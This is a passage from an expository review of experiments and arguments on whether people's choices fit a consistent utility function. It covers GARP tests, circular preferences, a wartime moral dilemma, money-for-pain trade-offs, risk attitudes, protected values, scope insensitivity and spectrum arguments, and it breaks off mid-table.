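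Students may be unusually good at such tasks, so Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts in each of 25 budgets, then received the money in one account from one budget, both picked at random with equal chances. The average score was 0.881. The median was 0.930, according to a presentation by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, but a tenth of participants scored 0.676 or less. So a utility function describes many people's choices almost exactly, but it describes some people's choices poorly.

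A high score doesn't show that a person chose sensibly. Someone who put every point in the first account would score 1, even when the second account was equally likely to pay out and the same budget would have bought twice as many points there. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and tested the combined set. The average score fell to 0.733. They also note that people may satisfy GARP by following a simple rule to cope with a complicated task. In that case, the preferences a researcher infers from their choices may not be their real ones.

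The inconsistency was probably due largely to mistakes. Among households with similar income and education, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability. If they are right, people with low scores may have values but struggle to act on them.

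### Do people have circular preferences?

A person who reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like Ruth with her sugar, is a bigger threat to a utility function than one who makes mistakes. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported finding such people. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Participants saw each chance as the shaded part of a disc, so they could hardly tell the chances of neighbouring gambles apart. Tversky expected them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart, which would make their preferences circular. He screened 18 students, selected the eight who seemed most likely to do this, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the predicted pattern.

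Tversky counted a preference as circular if the person chose A over B more than half the time, B over C more than half the time, and C over A more than half the time. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected that someone whose ranking varies can meet this condition without ever having circular preferences. Suppose a person ranks a stubbed toe, a headache and a cold from least to most bad, and uses each of these rankings on a third of all days:

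- toe, headache, cold
- headache, cold, toe
- cold, toe, headache

This person prefers the toe to the headache on two-thirds of days, the headache to the cold on two-thirds, and the cold to the toe on two-thirds. These majority preferences form a cycle, although the person's ranking on each day is transitive.

A stricter test adds up how often a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Any transitive ranking without ties agrees with one or two of these three preferences, never with all three or none, so however a person mixes such rankings, the frequencies must add up to between 1 and 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each frequency were 80 percent, they would add up to 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and to later experiments, and found that most of the data fitted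 transitive preferences that vary.

This makes stable circles look rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Someone whose preferences formed a circle in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half would choose each option in each pair 50 percent of the time. The frequencies would add up to 1.5 and pass the test. The result also gives only limited support to a single utility function, since a person who moves between three rankings needs three. But Tversky's gambles paid between $1.46 and $1.83 on average, and people's answers vary most when options are close in value. Philosophers have built much longer chains of small differences, with higher stakes, to challenge transitivity more strongly.

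### A dilemma with room for compromise

Most research on moral dilemmas allows only two answers, such as killing one person to save five or refusing to. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed a dilemma with answers in between, which let them test moral judgments with GARP. Two countries, A and B, have been at war for years, and A is certain to win. If A fights only with conventional weapons, millions of soldiers will die, half from each side. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner, so fewer soldiers will die. Participants chose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right.

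The 1,745 participants were American adults recruited online. They answered 21 versions of the dilemma in random order. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Everyone answered all 21 versions under two descriptions. In the baseline description, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the second, either the civilians supported the war (845 people) or the soldiers were volunteers (900 people). The dilemma is appealing as a test partly because people could compromise, and 71 percent did so under at least one description.

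The following three choices violate GARP. All numbers are in millions of lives.

| At risk | Options (civilians spared and soldiers saved) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 civilians, 6 soldiers | 3 and 0, 2 and 2, 1 and 4, 0 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| 2 civilians, 7 soldiers | 2 and 0, 1 and 3, 0 and 7 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 civilians, 7 soldiers | 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 0 and 7 | 0 and 7 |

When 3 million civilians are at risk, this person chooses "2 and 2" over "1 and 4", which saves more lives than "1 and 3". When 2 million are at risk, they choose "1 and 3" over "0 and 7". So they rank "2 and 2" above "0 and 7". But when 4 million are at risk, they choose "0 and 7" over "2 and 3", which saves more lives than "2 and 2", so they also rank "0 and 7" above "2 and 2". Guzmán and colleagues count this one circle as 15 violations, because each of the 10 pairs of its five outcomes is ranked both ways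 and each outcome is ranked above itself. A person could make up to 152 violations in the 21 versions.

The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of simulated people. Some answered at random. Others responded to incentives as participants did on average, because the computer gave them a randomly drawn participant's answer to each version. A third kind answered with perfect consistency except for one random mistake. These are the results for the baseline description:

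| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated, one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated, average response to incentives | almost 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated, random answers | almost 0% | 1% | 61 |

Under the other two descriptions, 77 or 78 percent of participants never violated GARP. People who always spare the civilians or always save the soldiers can't violate it, so the results for those who compromised are the most informative. Most of them had no violations either, and as a group they did better than simulated people who made a single mistake.

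The test depends on people describing the outcomes as lives saved out of those at risk, but participants read numbers of deaths, which the researchers then converted. In the table of three choices, "2 and 3" saves more lives than "2 and 2", but it leaves 2 million civilians dead instead of 1 million, with 4 million soldiers dead in both cases. Someone who ranked outcomes by the number of deaths could make all three choices without contradicting themselves, so some participants may have been more consistent than they appeared.

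### How much is a civilian worth?

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the average answers. They call it a rightness function, because it ranks outcomes by how morally right they feel. It contains the number of civilians spared, c, the number of soldiers saved, s, and two parameters, α and σ:

α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

The parameter α is the weight on civilians' lives, and σ determines how strongly the answers respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. The estimates of σ were all close to 2, and with σ at exactly 2 the function becomes

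√(αc) + √((1−α)s).

The square roots explain why people compromise. Each additional million soldiers saved adds less to the total than the million before, so at some point saving more no longer makes up for the civilians who would die.

We can use this simpler version to calculate an exchange rate. When equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive, saving one more civilian is worth √(α/(1−α)) soldiers. The last column shows what the function recommends when 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk:

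| Description | Weight on civilians (α) | Soldiers' lives per civilian life | Civilians sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.0 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.25 | 1.7 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.0 million |

So the exchange rate doubled between the first description and the last. But the victims' willingness, unlike a random number on a screen, is a plausible moral reason to treat them differently. Individuals also shifted in the direction this reason suggests. Sixty-nine percent never put more of the burden on a group when its members were unwilling than when they were willing, compared with less than 1 percent of the simulated people.

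### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues used the study partly to argue against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In this theory, the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while a separate reasoning process compares the costs and benefits. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm acts as an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against other values. Guzmán and colleagues inferred that, if so, people would never choose to kill some civilians but not others, and they took the many compromises as evidence against the theory.

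Greene (2023) replied in a letter that his dual-process theory leaves room for compromises. He also argued that it allows people to respond to incentives, and cited research on how the brain might combine emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that a dual-process theory had to explain why the compromises satisfied GARP, not just why they existed. They argued that no version of the theory could do this, because none included a process that picks the best available option.

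The data from Cosmides and colleagues are strong evidence against an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against anything, but weaker evidence against the version Greene defended. In one possible model, the emotional process gives each outcome a penalty that grows with the number of civilian deaths, the reasoning process gives it a benefit for the soldiers saved, and the person picks the outcome with the highest total. That total is a utility function, so the person's choices would be consistent, and they would include compromises if the penalty and benefit curves had suitable shapes. Cosmides and colleagues can fairly object that Greene's theory doesn't specify such a calculation. But GARP tests only whether some utility function fits the choices, not whether one process or two produced that function.

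### Do coherent choices come from underlying values?

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that a group can behave in an orderly way even if its members have no preferences. If shoppers each have $10 and divide it at random between apples and oranges, they will buy 5 oranges on average when an orange costs $1, and 2.5 when it costs $2, because the most they can buy falls from 10 to 5. Demand therefore falls when the price rises, as textbooks predict.

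The rightness function has the same weakness, because the researchers fitted it to average answers. The simulated people who responded to incentives had the same average answers as the participants, since the computer drew their answers from the participants' own. The function would therefore have fitted their averages equally well, with the same weights on civilians and soldiers, even though the simulated people made a median of 45 violations. The evidence that individuals weighed lives consistently comes from their own GARP results, not from how well the function fits.

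Those results rule out random choice for most participants, but three other explanations remain. People may have lasting values. They may give a partly arbitrary first answer and then stay consistent with it, as Ariely and colleagues suggest. Or they may build a function for the occasion and then discard it, which is what Guzmán and colleagues believe. These explanations differ mainly in what they predict outside a single sitting:

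| Explanation | Do the answers in one sitting satisfy GARP? | Does an irrelevant first question change the weights? | Are the weights the same weeks later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Rarely | There are no weights | There are no weights |
| Lasting values | Yes, apart from slips | No | Yes, unless the person changes their mind |
| Arbitrary first answer | Yes, apart from slips | Yes | Only if the person remembers the answer |
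| Function built for the occasion | Yes, apart from slips | Possibly | Only if the person builds it the same way again |

Guzmán and colleagues argue that participants couldn't have made their answers consistent by conscious effort, because the 21 versions contain 29 different outcomes and a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone whose first answer happened to treat one civilian as worth two soldiers could stay consistent without tracking comparisons, by applying that rate to the other 20 versions. In the experiment with the vinegar drink, an arbitrary first question shifted people's later answers in much this way. Since participants in the war study answered the versions in random order, researchers could check for a similar effect by comparing people who started with different versions.

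The evidence that people discard the function is also weaker than it looks. Seventy-eight percent of participants changed some of their answers when the description changed, and about half of these had no violations under either description. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that these people built a new function for each description. But a single lasting function could produce the same answers if it gave less weight to people who had supported or volunteered for the war. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to ask about the same war again after the first function should have faded.

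The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues came closer to this, because people returned over several days, and some participants' weights probably did change between sessions. For a utility function, it may not matter whether people store their weights or work them out afresh, because a researcher can predict their choices equally well if they reach the same weights each time.

In *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*, Crockett, Friedman and Oprea tested whether people's weights carry over to a different kind of task. In each of four sessions, 28 people divided money between two risky assets at 25 different prices, facing each price twice. The researchers used these choices to predict what would happen when groups of 12 traded the same assets. Prices and final holdings usually settled near the predictions. The exceptions were all groups whose predictions the researchers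 had already classified as fragile because small changes in preferences could upset them. So the choices people made alone helped predict what they would do in a market later in the same session. As in Becker's example, though, a prediction can be right for a group while individual members deviate from it in opposite directions.

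## Do trade-offs carry over to other people, other risks and moral values?

The budget experiments and the war dilemma each varied the terms of one kind of trade-off. A utility function for all of a person's values must also predict what they do when someone else bears the pain, when the outcome is uncertain, or when they refuse to name a price. Some average rankings hold across these changes, but exchange rates mostly don't.

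### A shock for a stranger

Most people want more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, found this by having people trade money against electric shocks. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the design. The experimenters divided 80 pairs of adults at random into deciders and receivers, who didn't know who their partners were. They matched the shocks to each person's own pain threshold, and the deciders knew this. Each decider made at least 150 choices, for example between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. Half the choices concerned shocks for the decider and half concerned shocks for the receiver, but the decider always got the money. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the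 choices. These were the average prices per shock:

| | Decider's own shock | Stranger's shock |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money wanted to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

A stranger's shock costs 20p more than one's own in both rows, but the ratio between the two prices is 2 in the first row and about 1.7 in the second. If either the difference or the ratio held in general, a researcher could work out someone's price for a stranger's pain from their price for their own.

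Later experiments confirmed that people put a higher price on a stranger's shocks than on their own, but found a different ratio. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave some people a placebo and others a drug before a similar task. In the first of two experiments, with 89 people, the placebo group's prices were 35p for their own shocks and 44p for a stranger's, a ratio of only 1.26. A single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, raised the prices to 60p and 73p without affecting people's pain thresholds, but barely changed the ratio, which was 1.22. In the second experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, did change the ratio by reducing the extra concern for strangers.

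The extra concern also doesn't extend to money. When Crockett's deciders could donate some of their winnings to charity, they gave an average of 20 percent. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of generosity more directly. Forty-seven people adjusted the division of 24 shocks between themselves and a stranger, and 25 of them also adjusted divisions of £24 in gains or debts. The estimated weight they gave to the stranger's outcome (κ), relative to a weight of 1 for their own, averaged 1.17 for pain and 0.81 for money.

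Suppose that the badness of a number of shocks is the square of that number. Someone who takes s of the 24 shocks and leaves the rest for a stranger then minimizes s² + κ(24 − s)² by taking 24κ/(1 + κ) shocks. They take about 13 and leave 11 if κ is 1.17, and the reverse if κ is 0.81. Most people would therefore share nearly equally with either weight. The estimate for pain was also too imprecise to rule out exactly equal concern, but the people who made both kinds of choices assigned strangers a significantly larger share of debt than of pain.

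### A shock for a stranger's benefit

In Crockett's experiments, deciders never suffered for someone else's profit. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) added this case. Sixty-three people, mostly students, accepted or refused 100 offers that combined up to $2 with a shock of varying strength. They considered the same offers under four arrangements, which varied whether they or the next participant felt the shock and which of the two got the money. The experimenters then carried out some of the accepted offers, chosen at random.

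A simple utility function makes a testable prediction about these arrangements. Suppose that the value of an offer is

own money + a × stranger's money − p × own pain − q × stranger's pain.

A person accepts when the total is positive, so the money they need per unit of pain depends on who gets what:

| Who feels the shock | Who gets the money | Money needed per unit of pain | Estimated weight of pain relative to money |
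|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Decider | p | Below 1 |
| Stranger | Decider | q | About 1 |
| Stranger | Stranger | q/a | About 1 |
| Decider | Stranger | p/a | Above 1 |

In the first two rows, q is larger than p, which replicates Crockett's result. The last row shows the opposite tendency. People accepted fewer offers when they had to suffer for a stranger's profit than when a stranger had to suffer for theirs.

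The two tendencies don't seem to fit together even if people care less about a stranger's money than about their own, so that a is below 1. In that case, the third row should be higher than the second by the same proportion as the fourth is higher than the first. But the two middle rows are about equal, which implies an a close to 1, while the other two imply an a well below 1. With only 63 people, the experiment could have missed a small difference between the middle rows, but the simple function looks wrong. A more complicated one might fit if people care more about a stranger's money when it compensates that stranger for pain.

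Individuals' exchange rates didn't fully carry over either. The weights people gave to pain and money in the first three arrangements correlated with one another, but none correlated with the weights in the fourth. Someone who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger pain wasn't especially willing to take a shock so that the stranger could earn money.

### Profit or a smaller loss

In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) tested whether the extra concern for strangers survives when people try to limit a loss instead of making a profit. Eighty people made 240 choices between a more painful option and a less painful one. The more painful option brought them a larger gain in half the choices and a smaller loss in the other half.

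The researchers modelled the value of choosing the more painful option as (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs, where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ now stands for the weight on shocks. A person is indifferent when this value is zero, so their price per shock is κ/(1 − κ), which is one unit of money when κ is 0.5 and 1.5 units when κ is 0.6. κ was clearly higher for a stranger's shocks than for people's own with gains, but did not differ significantly with losses.

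Loss aversion can't easily explain why people pay more to prevent a stranger's shock than their own. If lost money counts double, people should pay half as much to prevent each shock, whoever receives it. Prices of 20p for their own shock and 40p for a stranger's would fall to 10p and 20p, so they would still pay twice as much for the stranger.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people see hurting a stranger for profit as harming them, but less so when they are trying to limit a loss. In a second experiment, 46 people did the task once after a placebo and once after oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. After the placebo, they were more likely to describe the task as harming others when it involved gains than losses, and again showed extra concern for strangers only with gains. After oxytocin, they saw harm about equally in both versions and showed the extra concern in both. But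 they also chose the more painful option more often than after the placebo, so oxytocin didn't make them gentler overall.

Crockett and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that people are cautious because they don't know how much a shock hurts someone else. Suppose the decider values avoiding a shock at 20p but thinks the stranger is equally likely to value it at 10p or 50p. The average is 30p, so even someone who cared equally about both people would pay more to spare the stranger. But the stranger's pain was just as uncertain with losses as with gains, so this uncertainty can't explain why the difference disappeared.

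In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, Loued-Khenissi, Martin-Brevet and colleagues (2022) also found mixed support for the uncertainty explanation. In each of 63 pairs, one person bid for relief from painful heat, either for themselves or for the other person. Bids could go up to 20 units, worth 2 Swiss francs, and averaged 8.1 for themselves, 9.3 for a romantic partner and 9.5 for a stranger. Deciders gambled less with other people's pain than with their own, as the explanation predicts. But they bid nearly the same for romantic partners and strangers, though they presumably knew less about a stranger's pain. This comparison is weak evidence because it included only 20 couples.

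### Is there a single attitude to risk?

The first section's method for measuring how bad a broken toe is depends on how a person gambles. If someone is cautious in one gamble and bold in another, a number from one may not help predict what they choose in the other. Researchers have tested this by measuring people's attitudes to risk in many ways.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 such measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. In some, people said how willing they were to take risks. In others, they reported how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The rest were behavioural tasks, most of them for real money, in which people chose between lotteries or decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon that could burst.

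Questionnaires about willingness to take risks had an average correlation of only 0.06 with behavioural tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone who scores above the median on a questionnaire has about a 52 percent chance of scoring above the median on a task. The average correlation between tasks was also low, at 0.08. Yet the researchers extracted a general risk factor from the questionnaires and the reports of risky activities. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier scores. Under the same assumption, someone above the median the first time has about an 82 percent chance of being above it again.

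Random error can't explain all of the disagreement. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for the questionnaires and 0.46 for the tasks. Even if a questionnaire and a task measured the same trait, this much error would limit their correlation to about √(0.68 × 0.46), or 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.06 by 0.56 gives 0.11, a rough estimate of the correlation without random error.

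*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in long-running surveys, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. It estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for stated attitudes, 0.60 for reported activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Scores drifted over time, but part of the differences between people lasted for years. The correlation between two measures averaged 0.17, and about 0.1 or less when the measures were of different types. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed.

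Two measures can both be stable over time and still barely correlate with each other. Suppose that 6 percent of the variation in each comes from a shared attitude to risk, 60 percent from a lasting tendency that affects only that measure, and 34 percent from noise. Each measure will have a correlation of 0.66 with itself a year later but only 0.06 with the other. For example, people may be consistent in whether they insure their phones and whether they ride motorcycles, even though neither habit predicts the other.

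Such a person may still be coherent, because expected utility theory doesn't require the same boldness about motorcycles as about money. One utility function can cover both a love of speed and a hatred of unexpected bills. The weak agreement among behavioural tasks is more troubling, since most of them involve money. But the balloon task also involves learning, and a few of the tasks with described lotteries did share a factor of their own. Either way, a researcher can't use someone's choices between lotteries to predict which other risks they will accept.

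These correlations also measure only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone became twice as cautious between the two sessions, the correlation could still be perfect, even though each person's exchange rate between risk and money would have changed.

### Values that people say they won't trade

Some people reject any exchange rate for certain goods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a value people hold sacred, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In 2000 he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. But if he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long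 time. People who expect others to judge them like this have a reason to say "never" to a taboo trade-off, even if they would make it in practice.

In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. For example, someone may say it is wrong to cause the extinction of a species, however great the benefits. People with protected values also tended to say that quantity didn't matter, so destroying one species would be as wrong as destroying several. Taken literally, such a value violates the continuity condition from the first section, because if no benefit can make up for the loss of a species, then no benefit can justify even a tiny risk of that loss.

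Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people don't hold their protected values as strictly as they claim. People who had called a value absolute often accepted a trade-off when the harm was small enough or unlikely enough. They also often stopped calling the value absolute when the researchers asked them to think of counterexamples.

Such exceptions can let us estimate a range for someone's exchange rate even when they refuse a trade. Suppose someone would accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of a species' extinction to build a hospital, but would refuse a 1-in-1,000 risk. If they maximize expected utility, the extinction is between 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as the hospital is good. They could still refuse to cause the extinction with certainty for any benefit they can imagine, if none is large enough to outweigh it.

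They may instead treat very small risks as zero, in which case they would have a threshold for risks worth worrying about but no exchange rate for the species. A researcher could tell the two apart by changing the benefit. Someone with an exchange rate should accept a larger risk for ten hospitals than for one, while someone with a threshold should stop at the same risk for both.

People who refuse to put a price on a moral value may still rank it against others, but the ranking depends partly on how it is measured. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, had 75 students in Britain fill in a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The students also made 160 quick choices between examples of these values, such as whether it is worse to be cruel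 or promiscuous. On average, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.5, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about three-quarters of the pairs of values in the same order. Random rankings would match on half. Some of the mismatch is probably measurement error, since the students' answers to the questionnaire's items on care were not very consistent with one another.

### Inconsistency or a moral difference?

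A person who asks for 30p to take a shock and 50p to give one to a stranger may be inconsistent, or may have noticed a moral difference, since they can consent to their own pain but not to the stranger's. The victims' willingness in the war dilemma similarly gave people a reason to change their weights.

Self-interest allows the same two interpretations. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that it can influence moral judgment covertly, when people accept or reject the same conclusion depending on whether it suits them. It can also influence judgment openly, because ordinary morality often lets people refuse large sacrifices for others. Volz's participants may therefore have been selfish when they declined to suffer for a stranger's profit, or they may have thought nobody has a duty to do so.

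An experimenter could tell these apart by asking the same people what they would think of a stranger who declined to suffer for them. If they believe anyone may decline, they should accept the stranger's refusal too, but if they claim that permission only for themselves, they are being inconsistent.

Other proposed reasons why people charge more for a stranger's shock than for their own can also be tested. If they charge more because they don't know how much the shock hurts the stranger, the difference should shrink when they learn that the stranger would take the same shock for 30p. If they charge more because the stranger hasn't consented, the difference should shrink when the stranger agrees to the shock. If neither changes the difference, these reasons probably don't explain it, even if people give them when asked.

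The difference between gains and losses is harder to defend, because an experimenter can make the final results identical. Suppose one person starts with nothing and can gain £10 if a stranger gets five shocks or £15 if the stranger gets ten. Another starts with £20 and can lose £10 if the stranger gets five shocks or £5 if the stranger gets ten. In both versions, the person ends up with £10 after five shocks or £15 after ten. An experimenter could show people both versions side by side, ask whether the difference matters and why, and test whether their reason predicts their choices in new cases. If it does, the utility function should treat profiting from harm and avoiding a loss as different outcomes, as Broome's rule from the first section allows. If people instead decide the two versions are the same, they have to give up at least one of their two exchange rates, and their original choices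 don't determine which.

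## What happens when small trade-offs are multiplied or chained?

Small trade-offs are a poor guide to much larger ones. When the quantity of a good grows, the price people put on it usually grows much less, and sometimes hardly at all. Philosophers have also built chains of small trade-offs that each look right but together lead to a conclusion that looks wrong to many people.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

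The simplest way to extend a small exchange rate is to multiply it, which implies that someone who would pay $1 to save one bird would pay $100 to save a hundred. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested the weaker assumption that people pay more to save more birds. The researchers told shoppers in two Atlanta malls that migrating birds were dying in ponds of waste oil, and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

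The first group's average comes to 4 cents a bird. At that rate, saving 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000, about ninety times what the third group offered.

The experiment has weaknesses, but they could hardly hide an effect anywhere near ninetyfold. The researchers excluded 29 percent of the answers, and the rest varied widely enough to hide a modest effect. They also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so people who paid attention to the percentages had little reason to give very different answers. Exxon paid for the work after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected claims based on surveys of this kind, although one of the researchers writes that the company put no pressure on them.

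Kahneman and Knetsch's *Valuing public goods* (1992) cites a similar result, in which Toronto residents said they would pay only slightly more in taxes to preserve the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, Muskoka. The paper suggests that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing, which depends little on how much the contribution achieves. Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) objects that nobody had published a statistical test of this result. It also estimates from Kahneman's original graph that people would pay about 50 percent more for the whole province, which is more than "slightly" but still far from proportional.

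In 1999, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade proposed another explanation. A question about birds in oil ponds brings to mind a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. People price their feelings about that image, and the image is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying.

Researchers disagree about how common this insensitivity is. Carson listed more than 30 studies in which people who read about a larger or better programme offered significantly more than others who read about a smaller one. Burrows, Newman and colleagues reviewed 111 studies in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods* (2017) and found that 54 percent failed such a test. Whitehead writes in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that the oil company BP funded the book containing their review.

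Burrows and colleagues could also measure the elasticity of price with respect to quantity in 21 of the studies. An elasticity of 1 means that the price grows in proportion to the quantity. At 0.5, ten times the quantity multiplies the price by about 3.2, and at 0.1, it raises the price by only 26 percent. Elasticity was below 0.1 in nine of the 21 studies and above 0.5 in only three.

A price that grows slowly can still be reasonable. Carson describes a survey on raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but they valued a third much less because it would have toppled many of the rock towers the lake is famous for. They had noticed that the third rise was a different good, and multiplying their price for the first would not have accounted for this.

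The answers about birds are harder to defend in this way. If one utility function produced the three averages, the first 2,000 birds would be worth 4 cents each and the next 198,000 about a thousandth as much. Anyone who knew that other programmes already saved thousands of birds should then have offered almost nothing to save 2,000 more. Kahneman and colleagues mention an even larger discrepancy. People offered an average of $85 when asked only about protecting the Alaskan coast from oil spills, but allotted 29 cents to the same protection when asked to price a broad set of environmental programmes and then divide up the sum.

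### One person, several quantities

People respond far more to quantity when each person sees several quantities rather than just one. Carson reports that people in such tests almost always give higher prices for larger amounts. Kahneman and colleagues agree, and explain that comparing quantities draws attention to the number and helps people judge whether it is large.

In *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, Chung (2025) showed people the Amazon rainforest for nine minutes, in virtual reality or on video, then asked each of them what they would pay to protect 20 percent of it and 50 percent of it. The elasticities were 0.588 with virtual reality and 0.576 with video, so people would pay roughly 70 percent more to protect two and a half times as much forest. Comparing amounts doesn't always make people this sensitive to scope. Under a title that includes the phrase "an unsuccessful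 quest for scope sensitivity", *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* reports four studies with 2,045 people, in which researchers asked for donations to help one person and then larger and larger groups.

Even people who respond to quantity may not be multiplying by it. Kahneman and Ritov asked people about population declines in popular and unpopular animals. A larger decline raised people's contributions by about the same amount for every species. If people had multiplied an animal's value by the number lost, a larger decline would have raised contributions more for the popular animals. They seem to have added the size of the decline as a separate consideration.

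A person's answers about different quantities may also be consistent only because they remember their earlier answers, as may have happened with the prices for the annoying sound. Asking someone about one stubbed toe and a thousand together may therefore produce more consistent answers without revealing a price they already had.

### Headaches, specks of dust and torture

These surveys show how people respond to large quantities, but not how they should respond. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argued that preventing enough mild headaches would justify letting an innocent person die. Many people find this outrageous, but Norcross pointed out that they accept similar trades. A lower national speed limit would save lives, yet few people think it is wrong to keep a higher one for convenience.

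Suppose 50 million people with headaches each drive to a pharmacy, and each trip carries a 1-in-50-million risk of a fatal crash. Each driver makes a reasonable choice, but on average one of them will die and the others will get relief. Each driver compares only their own headache with a small risk to themselves. To conclude that 50 million headaches are as bad as a death, we also have to assume that harms to different people add up.

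In a more extreme version from 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye, with no further effects such as car crashes. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. If a speck is bad at all, and badness grows in proportion to the number of people, the specks are far worse than the torture. Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion.

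A chain of exchange rates can lead to the same conclusion. The forum post *Qualitative differences*, which argues against it, gives this example:

- 30 dust specks are about as bad as a slap.
- 10 slaps are about as bad as a punch.
- 10 punches are about as bad as a small cut.
- 10 small cuts are about as bad as a deep cut.
- 10 deep cuts are about as bad as having one's tonsils out without anaesthetic.
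- 10 such operations are about as bad as torture.

Each harm in the chain happens to a different person. Multiplying the six rates gives 3 million specks for one torture. Errors in the rates multiply too, so if each rate should have been twice as high, the answer should have been 64 times larger, or 192 million. Since an irrelevant number can raise the price people put on a small pain by half, nobody should trust the exact figure. But 192 million is still far smaller than 3^^^3, so correcting the rates wouldn't justify the view that the torture is worse than 3^^^3 specks.

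### A chain of forty-four steps

In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed spectrum arguments, which don't need exact exchange rates. These arguments also work within a single life, so they don't require adding up harms to different people. A typical one has four premises:

1. A pain becomes worse overall if it gets slightly milder but lasts much longer.
2. A series of such changes can lead from severe pain to pain that is barely noticeable.
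3. Barely noticeable pain, however long it lasts, is not worse than severe pain.
4. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Many people find each premise plausible, but the four can't all be true. Suppose someone begins with a day of pain at an intensity of 100, and each step makes the pain 10 percent milder and ten times longer:

| Step | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × days |
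|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 day | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 days | 900 |
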